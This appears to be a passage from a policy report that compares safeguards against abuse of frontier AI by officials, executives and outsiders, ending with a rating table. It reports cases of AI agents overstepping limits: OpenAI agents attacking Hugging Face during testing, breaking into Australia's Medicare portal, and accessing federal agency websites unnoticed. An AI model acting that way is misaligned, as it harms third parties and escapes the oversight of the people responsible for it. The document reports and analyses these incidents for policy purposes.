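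The more often courts hold developers liable for their customers' crimes, the more reason companies have to join Ball's plan. If courts rarely do so, a careless company loses little by staying out. But when companies join, victims lose a claim against the defendant most able to pay. The protection would not cover every harm. No customer was responsible when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's own test. A legal advocacy group has sued OpenAI over that attack, according to Görgen's *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (2026), and presumably still could under Ball's plan.

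Nobody has tried Ball's full plan on frontier AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been meeting since July to set up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027. But Görgen reports that Altman told employees the labs would have to create it without the government. It would then lack the public supervision the plan relies on, and as a single body it would face no competition from other inspectors.

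### A public laboratory alongside the companies

*The National Security Case for Public AI* (Sitaraman and Pascal, 2024) proposes that the government build its own data centres, train its own models and hire its own AI staff, while private companies continue to operate. If a contractor charged too much or refused a job, the government could do the work itself.

Governments could also regulate private AI companies like utilities. American law once barred railways from owning companies whose goods they carried, such as coal, because a railway that owned a coal company could overcharge rival coal companies for transport. A similar rule could separate chip makers, cloud providers and model developers. Google, which does all three, would have to split up. Another rule would make cloud companies serve all developers on equal terms, which would reduce the leverage of Amazon, Google and Microsoft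 over Anthropic.

Sitaraman and Pascal warned that a contractor might withhold a critical product because its leaders disagreed with the government. Lockwood asked when a major technology firm had ever done this. A partial example came in February 2026, when Anthropic refused to drop its last two limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude.

The same dispute also shows the main danger of the proposal. If the Pentagon had had its own frontier model, it would not have needed Anthropic's permission. A public laboratory protects the state from company executives, but it also removes a supplier's power to refuse an abusive order. Sitaraman and Pascal expect Congress, the courts and the press to watch a public laboratory more closely than a company. They also claim that it would be free from conflicts of interest. Lockwood calls that claim absurd, because people in government abuse power for profit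 too. The danger would be smaller if a civilian science agency ran the laboratory and the armed forces had no automatic right to its models.

Existing public programmes are tiny by comparison. The National AI Research Resource, a pilot that gives researchers access to computing power, relied on AI companies for some of that power. The Department of Energy requested $455 million for another programme, equal to about nine days of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Lockwood points out that most of the money for a public AI system would go to this infrastructure, not to the applications that help veterans or the poor.

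One proposal is for the government to build on its existing partnerships. A contractor runs Oak Ridge National Laboratory for the Department of Energy, for example, and anyone can contribute to PyTorch, open-source software that many companies use to train models. Building on these partnerships would be cheaper than duplicating the industry, but the government would still depend on private firms.

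In their 2023 essay *On the Need for an AI Public Option*, Schneier and Nathan Sanders concede that a public model might be worse than private ones and slower to improve, but they think wider access would be worth it. A model a year behind could still help schools and researchers, and people could compare its answers with a company's. It would be much less useful for limiting an executive who had superintelligence.

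### A project shared with allies

An allied project would give foreign governments a say over what the United States did with its AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership between the American government, its allies and AI companies. The partnership would begin with a small pilot and receive more funding if the pilot went well. Later it would absorb the remaining frontier projects and seek agreements with adversaries. The partners would train frontier models in highly secure facilities, and countries would join partly to get access to advanced chips.

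Belfield argues that a multinational AI project could be more legitimate than one led by a single state or by technology companies, and less prone to misuse. A president who wanted to use its models against domestic opponents would have to hide this from foreign staff or win their governments' agreement. Allies would also have bargaining power, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and most of those chips come from Taiwan.

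An ally's veto lasts only as long as the leading country respects it. In 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that neither country would use the atomic bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. Congress ended most nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1946, and Britain gave up its veto in 1948. Allies in a US-led AI project would be safer if they held something the United States could not replace quickly, such as data centres on their own territory or part of the key that decrypts the model.

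Part of Belfield's case was that frontier AI would soon be too expensive for almost any company. He estimated that a training run in 2030 might need 5 gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's spending plans suggest that companies may not need a government partner. Belfield also acknowledged that the plan makes less sense if better algorithms reduce the need for huge data centres.

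No such partnership exists. The nearest thing to it is shared testing, as when Britain's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra before release.

### Limits inside a single project

If the government created a centralized project, Congress could divide authority within it. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a board of technical experts with legal power to approve or reject the training of each new model and any expansion of what AI systems are allowed to do. A separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe before each stage. Technical staff as well as leaders could start an emergency pause. A worker who objected to a decision could have a representative argue the case without revealing the worker's name to managers.

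The project would report on its models every quarter, whenever a model showed one of a list of worrying abilities, and each time "effective compute" grew by a set factor. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more chips. In 2025 OpenAI required new tests when effective compute doubled, Anthropic when it grew fourfold and DeepMind when it grew sixfold. A hundredfold increase would trigger six, three and two rounds of tests respectively. Urgent warnings would also have to travel quickly. Hastings-Woodhouse would base the warning system on a government alert system set up in 1959, which in its first year cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one.

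Most of these features are meant to catch AI that becomes dangerous on its own. They would also restrain a director who wanted to seize power, because he would have to deceive the board and the risk team. They would do less to restrain a president who could replace the board. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not protect the head of a consumer finance agency from dismissal by the president, so even a carefully written law might not make the board secure. Controls on nuclear weapons have a similar gap. Two officers must act together to launch a land-based missile, which stops a rogue officer, but neither can veto a valid order from the president.

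Audit logs would help outsiders discover abuse. A log could record who gave each instruction, which model received it and what the model did. The software would give each entry a short code calculated from that entry and the code before it, so altering an old entry would change every later code. A court or congressional committee that kept a copy of the latest code could detect tampering without holding the secret records. But a log cannot show what someone did with a copy of the model on another computer, and it helps only if someone reads it.

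Congress has a mixed record of overseeing secret programmes. The NSA collected records of Americans' phone calls for years, with the approval of a secret court and the knowledge of congressional intelligence committees. The public found out from Edward Snowden in 2013, and two years later an appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorized the programme. The secret court and the committees had heard mainly the government's side and couldn't discuss the programme publicly.

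Oversight of AI will probably increase in January, when Democrats take over both houses of Congress. Lau and colleagues report that Senator Ed Markey joked about how many subpoenas they would issue. Committees can demand documents without the president's agreement, but Democrats would need two-thirds of the votes in each house to pass a law over his veto. Lau and colleagues give them 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, which would leave them 31 and 11 votes short if everyone voted. Some incoming committee leaders have also lobbied against a special AI panel because it would take work away from their own committees.

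### Publishing the weights

Publishing a model's weights limits both officials and executives, because neither can take back the copies. Outsiders can study the model, retrain it to remove a political slant, and keep using it if the developer closes. Ball lists competition, open science and the spread of technology among the benefits of publishing weights.

Open models also help criminals. Ball explains that anyone who has the weights can remove a model's safeguards, often with very little compute, and that the developer usually cannot monitor how people use it. In 2025 he thought the benefits of open frontier models probably outweighed the added risk, but that this could change as models improved.

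Open weights also disperse power less than they might seem to, because users still need chips to run the model. A government with a million chips could run 2,000 times as many copies as a university with 500. That gap would matter a great deal if citizens needed AI to resist a government that used it for surveillance and policing. A criminal looking for one flaw in a hospital's software would need far fewer copies than those citizens. Publishing a dangerous model may therefore help a small attacker more than it helps the public resist a powerful state. Defenders can use the same model to find and fix flaws, but hospitals and small businesses are often slow to install fixes.

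Keeping the weights secret only delays the danger. Ball estimates that a capability becomes about ten times cheaper within roughly a year. At that rate, a capability that costs $1 billion today would cost $10 million in two years. A developer could use the delay to give defenders early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos, and publish the weights once defenders had fixed most of the software flaws. This could work for hacking, but it would be much riskier for a model that helped people make biological weapons, because developers can patch software faster than anyone can protect people against such weapons.

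Open-weight release is the most widely tested of these safeguards, and developers were still using it in late 2026. So far it has distributed models that are months behind the best. Deciding whether to release a superintelligence would be harder, and whoever had the power to decide would also have considerable control over everyone else's access.

### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 applies only to companies. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) summarizes the one-page document, which SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed. Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous behaviour, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, and hire an external auditor, with an independent board committee overseeing both the team and the auditor. The accord is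 voluntary and suggests only that it may make sense "over time" to turn these promises into law.

Görgen objects that no public authority receives the auditors' reports or can punish a company that ignores them. The reports go to the company's own board. A board can dismiss a reckless executive, but it is unlikely to dismiss one who can replace its members. Zuckerberg can do this at Meta because he controls most of the shareholder votes.

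On 3 December, administration officials met the signatories to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies are supposed to have an internal team and an external auditor by the end of the month, and to announce by then how they will introduce the controls. They committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to have their board committees meet by then. None of these deadlines had arrived in early December, so it was too soon to judge whether the accord had changed anything. The companies also plan to meet regularly to agree on standards, which carries a legal risk because plaintiffs have already sued AI developers for allegedly coordinating to slow their work.

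### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Andrew Ferguson, the head of the Federal Trade Commission, and two other officials, Emil Michael and Scott Kupor. Michael wrote the Pentagon's case against Anthropic. Kupor was a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*.

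The group has 120 days, until about 1 February, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and the government's role. It is also reviewing how companies report AI incidents, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). Companies can be slow to report incidents. OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had broken into Australia's Medicare portal, but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it wrote to a public mailbox, Görgen reports.

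The force could help officials supervise companies, but it does not restrain the officials themselves. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, and its leader oversees the intelligence agencies that might want a powerful model for their own use. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* quotes Clayton as saying that "the risk of not being first is high", which suggests he may be reluctant to tell American developers to stop.

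### Evaluators and state auditors

Dario Amodei proposed in September that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside their laboratories. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). An embedded evaluator could watch a model during training and talk to the staff, while an ordinary auditor might see only the records the company had prepared.

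Some evidence suggests that outsiders would find problems a company misses. Görgen writes that researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, discovered that OpenAI's agents had accessed websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and that OpenAI had not noticed. He also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI employees had warned managers about poor monitoring during tests, months before the attack on Hugging Face. The managers replied that testing had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. An evaluator might have heard the same warning, but could have stopped the tests only if a contract or law allowed it. Both companies made their promises voluntarily, and no federal law would prevent them from dismissing the evaluators.

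State laws are harder for companies to abandon. Illinois requires safety audits, and California passed laws in October that create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring. In Utah, State Representative Doug Fiefia plans to reintroduce a bill that would make companies publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems.

The Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws with an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, but none of these is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out. Congress could go further by passing one. As introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new audit duties on developers. On 19 November, one of its sponsors released a summary of a revised version that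 would preserve stricter state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full text of the revised bill had not been published by the end of November.

Industry groups prefer one national standard because different state rules are expensive to follow, especially for small firms. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) reports that Fiefia objects to a proposed federal provision that would block some state laws for three years, a period he calls "a lifetime in AI". Both parties in Congress support mandatory rules for frontier developers, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the timing and scope of any law as uncertain under divided government.

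Because state audits bind OpenAI and Anthropic but not federal agencies, nationalizing a company could free it from them.

### How the safeguards compare

The ratings below are judgements about how each safeguard would work in practice. For a centralized project, "executives" means the people who run the laboratory.

| Safeguard | Abuse by officials | Abuse by executives | Misuse by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
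| Private inspectors | Some protection, unless officials threaten the inspectors | Moderate, if inspectors stay independent | Moderate, but only at companies that join |
| Public laboratory | Could make it worse | Moderate, because the state has an alternative | Little effect |
| Utility-style rules | Little effect | Strong against unfair treatment of rivals, weak against other abuses | Little effect |
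| Allied partnership | Moderate, while allies have leverage | Strong, if governments control the project | Strong, if the facilities are secure |
| Board, logs and congressional oversight | Weak if the president can replace the board | Strong | Some protection through better monitoring |
| Open-weight release | Moderate, but limited by access to chips | Moderate, for the same reason | Makes it worse |
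| White House accord | None | Weak, because companies report to their own boards | Some protection if the controls work |
| Embedded evaluators | Little effect | Moderate, while the company lets them stay | Some protection through earlier warnings |
| Super Intelligence Force | None | Little so far | Possible improvement in incident reporting |
| State audit laws | None over federal agencies | Moderate | Moderate, if auditors test the safeguards |
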